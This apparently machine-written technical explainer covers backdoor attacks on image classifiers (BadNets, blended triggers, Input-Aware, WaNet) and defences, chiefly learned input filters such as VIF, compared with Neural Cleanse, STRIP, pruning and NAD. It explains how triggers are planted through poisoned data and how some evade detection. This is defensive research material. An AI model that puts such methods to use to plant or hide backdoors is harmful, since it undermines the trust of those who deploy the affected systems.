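# Run-time input filtering against backdoors in neural networks

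## Backdoors, triggers and the place of an input filter

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker hides in a neural network during training and that appears only when the input carries a particular change, the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one does, but when a picture contains the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose, called the target class. In *BadNets*, one of the first papers on the subject, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a special sticker was on it. A yellow Post-it note worked as a trigger, and the backdoor reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs by less than 1 percent.

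An input filter is a defence that slightly alters every image before it reaches the classifier, to destroy any trigger the image contains. It does not change the classifier, and the defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like or whether the classifier has a backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets in, and why testing misses it

Training a large network takes data and computing power that many users lack, so they turn to outsiders. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) lists three openings for an attacker, who may supply the training data, run the training, or hand over a finished model. More recent work tends to group these into two. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) separates a data-collection scenario, where the attacker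 can alter only the training set, from a supply-chain scenario, where the attacker may control the whole training process.

In the data-collection case, the attacker takes some pictures, puts the trigger on them, labels them with the target class and adds them to the training set. The network then learns the trigger as it would any other feature that predicts a label. Few such pictures are needed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and got the target label on more than 90 percent of triggered inputs. Their attacker knew nothing about the network and had seen none of the other training pictures.

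A dishonest supplier has more freedom. At each training step, the supplier can, with some fixed probability, swap a clean example for a triggered copy that has the target label. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a probability of 10 percent for all the attacks it tests. The supplier can also change the training procedure, for instance by training a second network to design the triggers.

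A buyer would naturally measure the model's accuracy on pictures that the supplier never saw, and accept the model if the accuracy is high enough. Gu and colleagues assume this check, but it doesn't detect the backdoor because none of the buyer's pictures contains the trigger. A bigger test set of the same kind does not help. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 values with 256 possible settings each, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 180 patches before counting where they could be placed. With ordinary software a buyer could read the code, but nobody can yet read a network's weights in that way. Retraining may not remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the new classifier still did 25 percent worse on average when the trigger was present.

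Triggers and adversarial examples are both small changes to an input that make a network err. A backdoor attacker chooses the trigger pattern, or the rule that generates it, and trains the network to respond to it. An attacker using adversarial examples instead searches an honestly trained network for a weakness that nobody planted, and has to use whatever pattern the search finds. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognize properties of an input and treat them specially.

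### The blending formula

Many attacks put the trigger into the picture by a weighted average:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean picture, p is the trigger pattern, and x' is the triggered picture. For each pixel, the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern shows. The multiplication is pixel by pixel.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pattern's value there is 0.10. Where the mask is 0, the pixel keeps its value of 0.80. Where the mask is 1, the result is 0 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, so the pattern replaces the pixel completely, as a sticker would. With a mask of 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, the value drops from 204 to 186, a change a viewer could easily miss.

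An attacker who wants to escape notice has to keep the mask small overall, either by setting it to 1 on a few pixels and 0 everywhere else or by using a faint mask over the whole picture. Cutting out and repainting a suspicious corner can deal with a patch, but a defender has no particular region to remove when the trigger covers the whole picture.

### Five attacks for testing a filter

Do and colleagues tested their filters against five attacks that differ in just this respect. They adapted three of the attacks from older work by giving each several triggers instead of one.

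BadNet+ is based on the sticker attack of Gu and colleagues. It uses 20 small patches with random pixel values and positions, any one of which activates the backdoor. Noise-BI+ and image-BI+ are based on the "blended injection" of Chen and colleagues and mix a full-size picture into the input with a mask of 0.1 throughout. The picture is random noise in noise-BI+ and a real image in image-BI+. Do and colleagues tried fifteen real images and found that the classifier learned some far better than others, especially colourful, repetitive ones such as sweets or crayons. They also had trouble training with ten or more at once, so they kept the five that worked best.

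The fourth attack makes a new trigger for every picture. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran trained a classifier alongside a generator network that takes in a picture and returns a trigger pattern for it. One part of the training penalises similar patterns for different pictures. Another part puts the pattern made for one picture on a second picture and trains the classifier to label the result correctly, so that each trigger works only on its own picture. A defender who recovers one trigger therefore learns very little about the others.

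The fifth attack, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the image (4 by 4 in the paper's experiments), gives each point a small random shift, and interpolates the shifts smoothly to every pixel. The attacker uses the same warp for every image, but because it moves existing pixels, the change in pixel values differs from one image to the next. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to pick out the tampered images, WaNet's fooled them 38.6 percent of the time, compared with at most 8.7 percent for those of four earlier attacks.

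The table shows Do and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 without any defence. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures to which it assigns the attacker's label.

| Classifier | Trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
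|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | none | 94.82 | – |
| BadNet+ | one of 20 patches, 5 × 5 pixels | 94.88 | 100.0 |
| noise-BI+ | faint noise over the whole picture | 94.69 | 100.0 |
| image-BI+ | one of 5 faint images over the whole picture | 95.15 | 99.96 |
| Input-Aware | a new pattern for each picture | 94.58 | 99.43 |
| WaNet | a slight warp | 94.32 | 99.59 |

A buyer could not identify the model without a backdoor from clean accuracy alone. Two of the backdoored classifiers have higher clean accuracy, and the worst is half a percentage point lower. The success rates in the last two rows are also close to those originally reported (99.32 percent for Input-Aware and 99.55 percent for WaNet), so the filters were tested against attacks about as effective as the originals.

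Input-Aware and WaNet both train the classifier to ignore triggers that don't match exactly. The Input-Aware model of Do and colleagues still gave the true label for 88.68 percent of pictures carrying another picture's trigger, and their WaNet model did so for 92.58 percent of pictures with a randomly disturbed warp. A filter may therefore only have to damage such a trigger, rather than undo it exactly. However, Nguyen and Tran report that the Input-Aware backdoor survives simple smoothing and a reduction in the number of colours, and that WaNet still worked nearly every time when they photographed the warped pictures off a screen.

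All the figures in the table come from single-target attacks, in which every triggered picture gets the same label whatever it shows. In an all-target attack, the wrong label depends on the right one. A triggered picture of class 0 is labelled class 1, a picture of class 1 is labelled class 2, and so on, with the last class labelled as class 0. Success rates on CIFAR-10 are then lower, around 94 percent for the four attacks that Do and colleagues trained in this mode (they could not train WaNet this way). That is almost the same as the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, presumably because the network has to recognise the true class before it can shift the label by one.

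In late 2025, Iwahana and colleagues described attacks newer than these five that also disguise the trigger's effect on the network's internal activity. The five are still a useful first test for a filter because they include patches, whole-image blends, per-picture patterns and geometric changes.

### Where the filter sits

A defender can clean the training data, inspect or repair the finished model, or act on each input as it arrives. Someone who buys a finished model can't clean its training data, and many methods for inspecting or repairing models depend on assumptions about the trigger or the target class. Do and colleagues tried to reconstruct the triggers of an Input-Aware model from clean pictures in three ways and with an established method, but none of the attempts recovered the real triggers. They then stopped looking for the trigger and placed a filter, F, between the input and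 the unchanged classifier, C, which receives the filtered picture F(x) instead of x.

They ask two things of such a filter:

- If the picture is clean, the filtered version should look much like it and keep its label.
- If the picture carries a trigger, the filtered version should come out close to the clean original, without the trigger, and get the original's label.

To meet the second condition, a filter must do more than disable the trigger. If it blurs a stop sign carrying the trigger so badly that the classifier labels it a tree, the car still does not stop. The attack has failed only in the sense that the classifier did not see the speed limit sign the attacker wanted.

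Do and colleagues use an autoencoder as the filter. Its encoder compresses the picture into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds a picture from that list. Whatever does not fit into the list is lost, and the defender hopes that this includes the trigger. The two conditions conflict here, because a very capable autoencoder reproduces the trigger along with the rest of the picture, while a weak one loses both the trigger and the features that tell a cat from a dog. The defender must also strike this balance without any triggered pictures to practise on. Do and colleagues assume only access to the classifier and a clean validation set, which is a collection of labelled, trigger-free pictures (7,000 of them for CIFAR-10). One of their solutions is a variational autoencoder, which limits how much information gets through.

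A filter also adds computation at run time, since every input has to pass through it. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists input purification among the defences that are attractive for deployment but add delay and false alarms. It warns that triggers fitted to each input, or built to withstand transformations, can get past these defences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on backdoors, describes the importance of redundant defences as a critical insight, which supports using a filter alongside other safeguards.

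### Three measures

Each of the two conditions can fail separately, so one number is not enough. Do and colleagues report three, and lower is better for each.

- The clean-accuracy drop is the accuracy on clean pictures without the filter minus the accuracy on the same pictures with it.
- The attack success rate, which they call "Trojan accuracy", is the share of triggered pictures that still get the attacker's label after filtering.
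- The recovery drop is the accuracy on clean pictures without the filter minus the accuracy on their triggered copies after filtering.

One example is the filter AIF, which was trained against a network that generates triggers and tested on CIFAR-10 against the image-BI+ attack. The test set has 3,000 pictures. Without the filter, the classifier gets 2,854 clean pictures right, or 95.13 percent. With the filter, it gets 2,697 right, or 89.90 percent, so the clean-accuracy drop is 5.23 percentage points.

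Now the attacker adds a trigger to all 3,000 pictures. The attack success rate counts only the 2,700 that do not belong to the target class, because the attacker's label is correct for the other 300. After filtering, 53 of the 2,700 still get the attacker's label, so the attack success rate is 1.96 percent, down from almost 100 percent. The classifier labels 2,641 of the 3,000 triggered pictures correctly, or 88.03 percent, so the recovery drop is 95.13 − 88.03 = 7.10 points.

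The counts also show how the attack success rate can make a filter look better than it is. After filtering, the classifier gets 359 triggered pictures wrong, but it assigns only 53 of them to the attacker's target class. The other 306 are ordinary mistakes, compared with 146 mistakes of all kinds on clean, unfiltered pictures. A filter that turned every input into the same grey square could bring the attack success rate to zero, provided the classifier did not assign grey squares to the target class, but the failure would show up as a recovery drop of about 85 points.

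The attack success rate can also overstate an attack's success when the classifier is mediocre. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that Do and colleagues sorted into eight classes, even a classifier without a backdoor is right only about 79 percent of the time. Some pictures would be misclassified into the target class with or without a trigger, and the measure counts them as successful attacks. A rate of 10 percent on CelebA is therefore less alarming than the same rate on CIFAR-10, though Do and colleagues did not try to estimate how much of it comes from ordinary error.

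## Deciding whether an input filter suits the case

Someone who already has a finished classifier and suspects a backdoor has four options, apart from throwing the classifier away:

- reconstruct the trigger from the classifier, which also reveals the target class;
- detect inputs that carry a trigger and reject them;
- repair the classifier's weights so that it stops responding to the trigger;
- filter every input.

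Discarding an infected classifier is often difficult. Wang, Yao and colleagues noted in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that a user may have only the infected model and some validation images, with no training data for retraining and no other supplier for an unusual task. In 2022, Do and colleagues compared their filters with methods from each of the other three families, and the filters did not perform best in every comparison.

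### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut. A small patch is enough to push any picture into the target class, while pushing every picture into some other class takes a much larger change. The method therefore takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that sends clean pictures to that label. It uses the blending formula from the previous section, but now the mask m and the pattern p are the unknowns. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimise

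(classification loss for label t) + λ · |m|

The first term falls as more pictures receive label t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the size of the patch, and λ sets its weight. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99 percent of the pictures receive label t.

This gives one mask per label, and an outlier test then checks for unusually small masks. The test finds the median mask size and the median distance of the sizes from it, then multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A label is suspect if its mask is more than two of these scaled distances below the median. For example, if the median size is 60 and the median distance is 5.5, the scaled distance is about 8.2. A label with a mask of size 15 is then about 5.5 scaled distances below the median, so it is suspect.

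All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The search took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, or 1.3 hours when they abandoned unpromising labels early.

The method requires that the trigger be small, that most labels have no backdoor, and that the trigger work on any picture. Wang and colleagues tested the first two conditions on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 labels. Detection failed once the patch grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, although the search still recovered the correct trigger for each. Several triggers for one label were less of a problem. One run found only one of nine, but three rounds of searching and repairing brought each trigger's success rate below 5 percent.

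Do and colleagues say Neural Cleanse assumes a single target class, which is a stricter condition than its inventors require. An all-target attack breaks either version of the assumption, and in the 2022 tests Neural Cleanse failed completely against such attacks. It probably failed in the search for a shortcut, before the outlier test. The wrong label in these attacks depends on the right one, so no patch sends every picture to one label and there is no shortcut to find.

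Neural Cleanse had mixed results against triggers that vary with the picture. It classified the WaNet models as clean on three of the four datasets but flagged the Input-Aware models on three of the four. The second result surprised Do and colleagues, because Nguyen and Tran had reported that the Input-Aware attack escapes Neural Cleanse entirely. Flagging a model does not remove its backdoor. Do and colleagues removed the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger until clean accuracy had fallen by 10 percent, but the Input-Aware attack still succeeded on 38 percent of triggered pictures on GTSRB and 93 percent on CelebA.

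### Three failed searches for an input-specific trigger

Do and colleagues then asked whether a more flexible search could find the Input-Aware triggers. They kept almost the same loss as Neural Cleanse, which rewards the target label and penalises a large trigger, but let the trigger differ from picture to picture. They modelled it in three ways:

- a separate mask and pattern for each clean picture, adjusted directly;
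- a generator network that takes in a picture and returns a mask and a pattern for it;
- a generator network that returns a complete altered picture, with the trigger defined as the difference from the original.

Direct adjustment gives triggers only for the pictures the defender already holds, while a generator can also be applied to new ones. None of the three searches recovered the real triggers, and neither did Neural Cleanse. The evidence is example pictures in which the reconstructed triggers look nothing like the attacker's. That is enough to reject these three searches but does not prove that every search must fail.

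A likely reason is that any small change that produces the target label gives a low loss. Few small changes do this across thousands of pictures, and the real trigger is one of them. If the trigger can differ for each picture, the search can return an ordinary adversarial example instead, and networks have many of these even without a backdoor.

After the searches failed, Do and colleagues turned to filtering, which needs no reconstructed trigger. Their filtered pictures show that the filters mostly blurred the BadNet+ and Input-Aware triggers without fully removing them, which was enough to deactivate them.

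In late 2025, Iwahana and colleagues found another way around the problem by moving the search from the pixels to the network's last hidden layer, where each picture is represented as a list of numbers. For each class, they compute the smallest single shift that, added to the numbers of every clean picture, would put them all in that class. Different pixel triggers can produce much the same shift at this layer. On CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class was 2.9 standard deviations shorter than average for both Input-Aware and WaNet, while the shortest shift in a clean model was only 1.5 standard deviations shorter. The method picked the right target class for all six attacks on all three datasets, though every attack had a single target and the threshold has to be set for each dataset. Input-specific triggers therefore no longer defeat every method of this family, and a defender can learn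 the target class and repair the model without seeing the trigger.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

STRIP, a detector from 2019, checks each input as it arrives. It mixes the picture with 100 random clean pictures, one at a time, and measures how much the classifier's answers vary. The answers should be uncertain for an ordinary picture, but a trigger that survives the mixing should keep producing the target class with high confidence.

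STRIP measures this uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. STRIP averages the entropy over the 100 mixtures and rejects the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender decides how many false alarms to accept and uses clean pictures to set the threshold accordingly.

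The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that STRIP missed in tests by Do and colleagues, using a threshold that rejects one in ten clean pictures. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | BadNet+ | noise-BI+ | image-BI+ | Input-Aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.15 | 92.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 95.75 | 96.20 | 96.90 |
| GTSRB | 0.00 | 0.00 | 44.75 | 97.15 | 91.65 |
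| CelebA | 7.70 | 14.70 | 54.45 | 1.00 | 96.20 |

Do and colleagues attribute the high figures for Input-Aware and WaNet to STRIP's assumption that all inputs share one trigger. This explanation is incomplete, because STRIP caught 99 percent of the Input-Aware pictures on CelebA. The triggers there were just as specific to their pictures: the classifier gave the true label for 77.16 percent of pictures carrying another picture's trigger, against 78.18 percent of clean ones. STRIP needs a trigger that survives mixing. A trigger made for one picture apparently can, perhaps because part of that picture remains in the mixture.

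They also call STRIP effective against the patch and blend attacks, but the image-BI+ column does not support this. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed nearly all the pictures with a real image blended in, though it caught almost all of those with noise blended in at the same strength. Random noise contains many distinct patterns, some of which probably survive STRIP's mixing, and a real image may have fewer. This would not explain why STRIP caught every image-BI+ picture on MNIST.

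Even a perfect detector only identifies which inputs to distrust. *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that encounters a traffic sign with a suspicious sticker. The car can't ignore the sign, so it needs the correct label. Rejection is less of a problem for a system that can hand the picture to a person or ask for another one.

### Repairing the weights

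A defender can also try to remove the backdoor from the network itself. Network pruning is based on the idea that the neurons least active on clean images are the most likely to serve the backdoor. It ranks neurons by their average activity on clean data and switches off the least active first, until clean accuracy has dropped by an agreed amount. It assumes nothing about the trigger's shape or the number of target classes, but it does assume that the backdoor relies largely on neurons that do little else.

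In the 2022 tests, pruning reduced every attack's success rate to 15 percent or less only on MNIST, and only once clean accuracy had dropped by 10 percent. With the same drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attacks still succeeded on 57 to 100 percent of triggered pictures.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains the classifier in two steps. The defender first trains a copy of the classifier further on clean pictures, hoping to remove most of the backdoor. The defender then trains the original classifier (the student) to match the attention of this copy (the teacher), meaning the parts of a picture where the teacher's internal activity is strongest. NAD makes no assumptions about triggers or targets, but it depends on clean training weakening the backdoor in the teacher.

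The table compares NAD with the filter AIF on CIFAR-10, using the three measures from the previous section. Lower is better throughout.

| Attack | Clean-accuracy drop: NAD | AIF | Attack success rate: NAD | AIF | Recovery drop: NAD | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ | 3.81 | 5.60 | 35.71 | 2.37 | 41.68 | 9.03 |
| noise-BI+ | 2.52 | 4.87 | 1.81 | 1.14 | 28.89 | 6.02 |
| image-BI+ | 3.87 | 5.23 | 1.63 | 1.96 | 18.92 | 7.10 |
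| Input-Aware | 2.98 | 5.28 | 1.81 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 11.87 |
| WaNet | 2.95 | 4.30 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 5.42 | 5.67 |

NAD reduced clean accuracy less than AIF did against every attack, and it was clearly better against Input-Aware. It was weak at recovering the correct label when the trigger was a patch or a blend. With noise-BI+, the repaired classifier almost never gave the attacker's label, but its accuracy on the triggered pictures was still 29 points below normal because it often gave other wrong labels.

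The ranking also depends on the dataset. On GTSRB, NAD lost no clean accuracy, and image-BI+ succeeded on only 0.05 percent of pictures, against 7.47 percent with AIF. On MNIST, the two blend attacks still worked on more than 80 percent of pictures after NAD. Tuning may partly explain this. Do and colleagues used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the one in the original NAD paper because the original rate reduced clean accuracy too much, and the lower rate may also leave more of the backdoor in place.

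Repair has improved since then. Iwahana and colleagues compared nine repair methods against six single-target attacks, including Input-Aware and WaNet. In their comparison, fine-pruning also targets neurons that are inactive on clean data. FT-SAM and SAU, both from 2023, retrain the network without first identifying suspicious neurons. Their own method retrains the classifier to predict the correct label even when they add the target-class shift to an image's hidden representation. The figures are percentages averaged over the six attacks.

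| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Attack success rate | GTSRB: clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.73 | 99.71 | 94.23 | 98.95 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.48 | 19.57 | 94.83 | 65.36 |
| FT-SAM | 92.86 | 2.02 | 94.57 | 34.09 |
| SAU | 89.96 | 1.14 | 92.85 | 0.09 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.24 | 2.43 | 93.94 | 2.39 |

The averages don't show that some defenses failed completely against particular attacks. Fine-pruning did nothing against the plain BadNets patch on either dataset, and FT-SAM did nothing against it on GTSRB. SAU and the 2025 method are more consistent, and on CIFAR-10 they lowered clean accuracy by about 4 and 1.5 points, respectively. AIF lowered clean accuracy by between 4 and 6 points in the 2022 tests, but those tests used different versions of the attacks, so the comparison is rough.

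A defender who can change the weights and mainly fears a single-target attack should therefore try one of the newer repairs before building a filter. However, Iwahana and colleagues report only how often triggered pictures still get the attacker's label, not how often they get the right one. NAD's result on noise-BI+ shows that the first rate can be a poor guide to the second, so the defender would have to measure recovery separately.

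### What a trained filter requires

The filters of Do and colleagues leave the classifier untouched, but training them takes four things.

To train the filter, the defender in practice needs the classifier's weights, because the filter learns partly from the classifier's errors on filtered pictures, and those errors must be traced back through the classifier to the filter. Someone who can only send pictures to a remote service and read the labels can't train it this way. An older filter, Input Processing, learns only to reproduce its input, so it needs neither labels nor the classifier. But it left the WaNet attack working on 35 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 5 percent for the plain version of the newer filter, which differs mainly in using the classifier's errors.

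Do and colleagues used 7,000 clean labelled pictures each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 8,826 for GTSRB and 13,904 for CelebA. These made up 70 percent of each dataset's official test set, and they kept the rest to measure the results. Few buyers have that many labelled pictures to spare, and the fewer they have, the more the filter is likely to reduce accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues gave each repair method 5 percent of the training set, or 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. STRIP needs only enough pictures to mix with its inputs and set a threshold.

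**Training time.** The standard schedule is 600 passes over the clean images in batches of 128, or about 33,000 updates for CIFAR-10. Each update runs through both the filter and the classifier. AIF must also train the network that generates its triggers. NAD took 30 passes in the same tests.

**An extra network at run time.** Repaired weights avoid this cost, because the network stays the same size or shrinks.

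Different items on this list limit different defenders. The customer of a remote service lacks the gradients but can still alter pictures before sending them, using a standard codec or a purifier trained by someone else. A company with the weights but only a few hundred labelled pictures will struggle to train a good filter. A maker of small devices may have the data and the weights but no spare computing power on the device, and would do better to repair the model. The filter fits best where the defender can use the weights to train it but must not change the deployed model, for instance because a regulator has approved that exact version.

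Ahlers and colleagues designed FIRE for defenders who can't train anything. It needs 100 clean pictures and access to the classifier's internal activity. It uses the triggered inputs that arrive to estimate the direction in which a trigger pushes that activity, then subtracts it. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller of two networks, FIRE correctly labeled 64 to 86 percent of triggered pictures, depending on the attack, after it had received ten of them. It took 12 to 17 milliseconds per picture, about a hundredth of the time taken by a purifier built on a large image generator. However, FIRE relies on a separate detector to flag triggered pictures, so it can't correct those the detector misses.

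### What "assumption-free" means

Do and colleagues claim that their filters make no assumption about the number of triggers, the number of target classes, or whether the trigger depends on the input. This is true of the design, since the training doesn't single out a target class or rely on a trigger being repeated. The filters also worked against most of the all-target attacks.

Filtering relies on the trigger being easier to remove than the features that identify the class. The two blend attacks are equally effective without a defence, but on CIFAR-10 the plain autoencoder filter cut the success rate of noise-BI+ to 1 percent and left that of image-BI+ at 37 percent. On GTSRB the figures were 0.03 and 52 percent. An autoencoder learns to rebuild real pictures, so it tends to discard random noise and keep a faint image of sweets or crayons. VIF and AIF narrow this gap a good deal, but on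 GTSRB image-BI+ still succeeded against them more often than any other attack.

Do and colleagues admit that their filters need suitable settings. They argue that this is less dangerous than the assumptions behind older defences, because an attacker cannot control the defender's settings but can easily add a second target class. The argument is sound for settings such as the amount of compression, but it doesn't cover the trigger, which the attacker chooses. Some attacks use physical objects as triggers, and a filter good enough to preserve a face will probably preserve the glasses on it. An attacker who expects a filter can also look for a pattern that survives it.

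The clean pictures must also be free of triggers and resemble the pictures the classifier will receive in use. Both conditions were guaranteed in the 2022 tests because the training and test pictures came from the same official test set. A defender who collects pictures independently has to check both.

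## Training a filter by lossy compression

VIF (Variational Input Filtering), one of the filters that Do and colleagues propose, learns to rebuild clean pictures from a limited amount of information, in the hope that any trigger will be lost. JPEG compression also discards information, but by a fixed rule, while VIF uses the clean pictures and the classifier to learn what to keep. Its training loss combines a reconstruction term from a 2017 filter, the classifier's loss, which IF (plain Input Filtering) adds, and a penalty on information, which VIF adds.

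### An autoencoder that only learns to copy

In *Neural Trojans* (2017), Liu, Xie and Srivastava put an autoencoder in front of a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained the autoencoder on 60,000 clean MNIST images to minimise the mean squared difference between each image and its reconstruction.

An autoencoder trained this way is good at rebuilding pictures similar to its training pictures. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that it should still rebuild other pictures according to the distribution it learned, so the output should differ a lot from the input, which may disable the trigger.

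Liu and colleagues used whole pictures of the numeral 4 in various computer fonts as triggers, rather than adding a trigger to a clean picture. They trained ten backdoored classifiers, each assigning the printed 4s to a different digit from 0 to 9. The filter reduced the share of printed 4s that received the attacker's label from 99.2 percent to 9.8 percent. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 2.36 points.

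The remaining 9.8 percent probably comes from how success is measured, rather than from attacks that got past the filter. Suppose the filter had disabled the backdoors completely, so that all ten classifiers gave a filtered picture the label an honest classifier would give. That label, whatever it was, would be the attacker's label for exactly one of the ten, so the average success rate would be 10 percent. Liu and colleagues report that the backdoored classifiers agreed with an honest one on 96.8 percent of the filtered triggers, which fits this explanation.

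The filter did about as well as the measure allowed, but the test was easy because a printed numeral differs from handwriting all over, while a small patch or a faint blend leaves most of a clean picture intact. The experiment also didn't test whether such a filter restores a picture underneath the trigger, because the printed numerals had no picture underneath.

The Input Processing filter tested by Do and colleagues is the same kind of autoencoder. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of the patch and noise attacks to less than 3 percent, but image-BI+ still succeeded on 35.85 percent of triggered pictures, WaNet on 34.85 percent and Input-Aware on 20.48 percent. On CelebA, image-BI+ and WaNet each still succeeded on about three quarters of them.

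### Adding the classifier's loss

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to what the classifier will do with a picture. An error too small to notice can fall on the few details that separate two classes, or leave in place the few that activate a backdoor. IF therefore passes the filtered picture through the classifier during training and adds the classification loss:

−log p(y | F(x)) + λ1 · ‖F(x) − x‖

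Here F(x) is the filtered picture, y is the true label, and p(y | F(x)) is the probability the classifier assigns to y. The first term, the classification loss, is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The second term is the distance between the filtered picture and the original, with a weight λ1 of 1.0. Both terms are necessary. With the classification loss alone, the filter could output any pattern that got the right label, whether or not it resembled the input.

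This change cut WaNet's success rate from 34.85 to 4.82 percent on CIFAR-10, from 62.33 to 9.83 percent on GTSRB, and from 76.49 to 15.21 percent on CelebA. Do and colleagues write that the classification term ensures that the filtered picture cannot harm the classifier, even if it looks very similar to the input. This claim is too strong, because the training minimises the term only on clean pictures, and the 15 percent success rate on CelebA is still high.

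The gain against WaNet may have more to do with the filter's own errors. An autoencoder blurs edges and moves them slightly, and a classifier trained to respond to a slight warp could respond to these errors as it does to its trigger. Results on clean GTSRB pictures support this. The copying filter reduced the WaNet classifier's accuracy by 10.73 points, but reduced that of the other four backdoored classifiers by at most 0.42 points each. With the classification term, the WaNet classifier lost only 0.08 points, so the filter had apparently learned to avoid the errors that affected this classifier. The CelebA results fit this explanation less well, since the WaNet classifier lost between 2 and 2.5 points there with either filter.

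The classification term made little difference against image-BI+. With it, the attack's success rate rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 35.85 to 37.48 percent, and barely changed on GTSRB. This is not surprising, because neither term penalizes the filter for keeping a faint real picture, as both are already low when the filter copies a clean picture exactly.

### Limiting information with noise

An ordinary autoencoder turns a picture into a list of exact numbers. Each number can in principle hold any amount of detail, so keeping the list short isn't enough to limit the information. A variational autoencoder sets an explicit limit by adding noise to the numbers.

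For each entry in the list (a latent variable), the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The value that goes to the decoder is

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is a new random number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If two pictures have means that differ by much less than σ, their values of z overlap almost entirely and the decoder can't tell the pictures apart by this variable.

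With nothing to stop it, the training would shrink σ almost to zero and undo the noise. VIF therefore adds a penalty for the difference between each variable's distribution and the standard normal distribution, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one variable it is

KL = ½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Take a variable with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then μ² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ln σ² = −1.386, so

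KL = ½ · (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.82

The KL is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A more precise variable has a higher KL. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL is 2.31 nats. It is zero only if the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then z is noise with the same distribution for every picture, so it gives the decoder no information about the picture.

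The full loss of VIF is

−log p(y | F(x)) + λ1 · ‖F(x) − x‖ + λ2 · KL

where KL is now the sum over all latent variables. Do and colleagues set λ1 to 1.0 and λ2 to 0.003. The second weight can be so small because there may be thousands of latent variables. If those of one picture cost 1,000 nats together, the penalty adds 3 to the loss.

λ2 is the amount that each nat of information adds to the training loss. The variable in the example adds 0.82 × 0.003, or about 0.0025. Keeping it lowers the total loss only if its information reduces the classification loss and the reconstruction error by more than 0.0025 combined. Otherwise, letting the variable turn into noise gives a lower loss.

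Each update of the filter takes five steps:

1. Take a batch of clean pictures with their labels.
2. Run the encoder to get a mean and a standard deviation for every latent variable, and draw the values of z.
3. Run the decoder on these values to get the filtered pictures.
4. Run the unchanged classifier on the filtered pictures and compute the three terms.
5. Trace the loss back through the classifier and the decoder to the encoder, and adjust the filter's weights but not the classifier's.

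Because z is a simple formula in μ and σ, the last step can pass through the random draw as it would through any other calculation. Do and colleagues make these updates with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. They also apply random flips, crops and rotations of up to 10 degrees to the clean pictures. Someone copying these settings for traffic signs should leave out the flips, because a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right".

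### Why the penalty compresses

The KL term measures the distance from a bell curve. Do and colleagues justify the method with an identity that shows why a small distance means little information, which isn't obvious.

Write q(z | x) for the distribution of latent values that the encoder gives for picture x, and p(z) for the standard normal distribution. Write q(z) for the average of q(z | x) over all pictures. This aggregate is the distribution of latent values for somebody who doesn't know which picture went in. By definition, the KL divergence averaged over all pictures is

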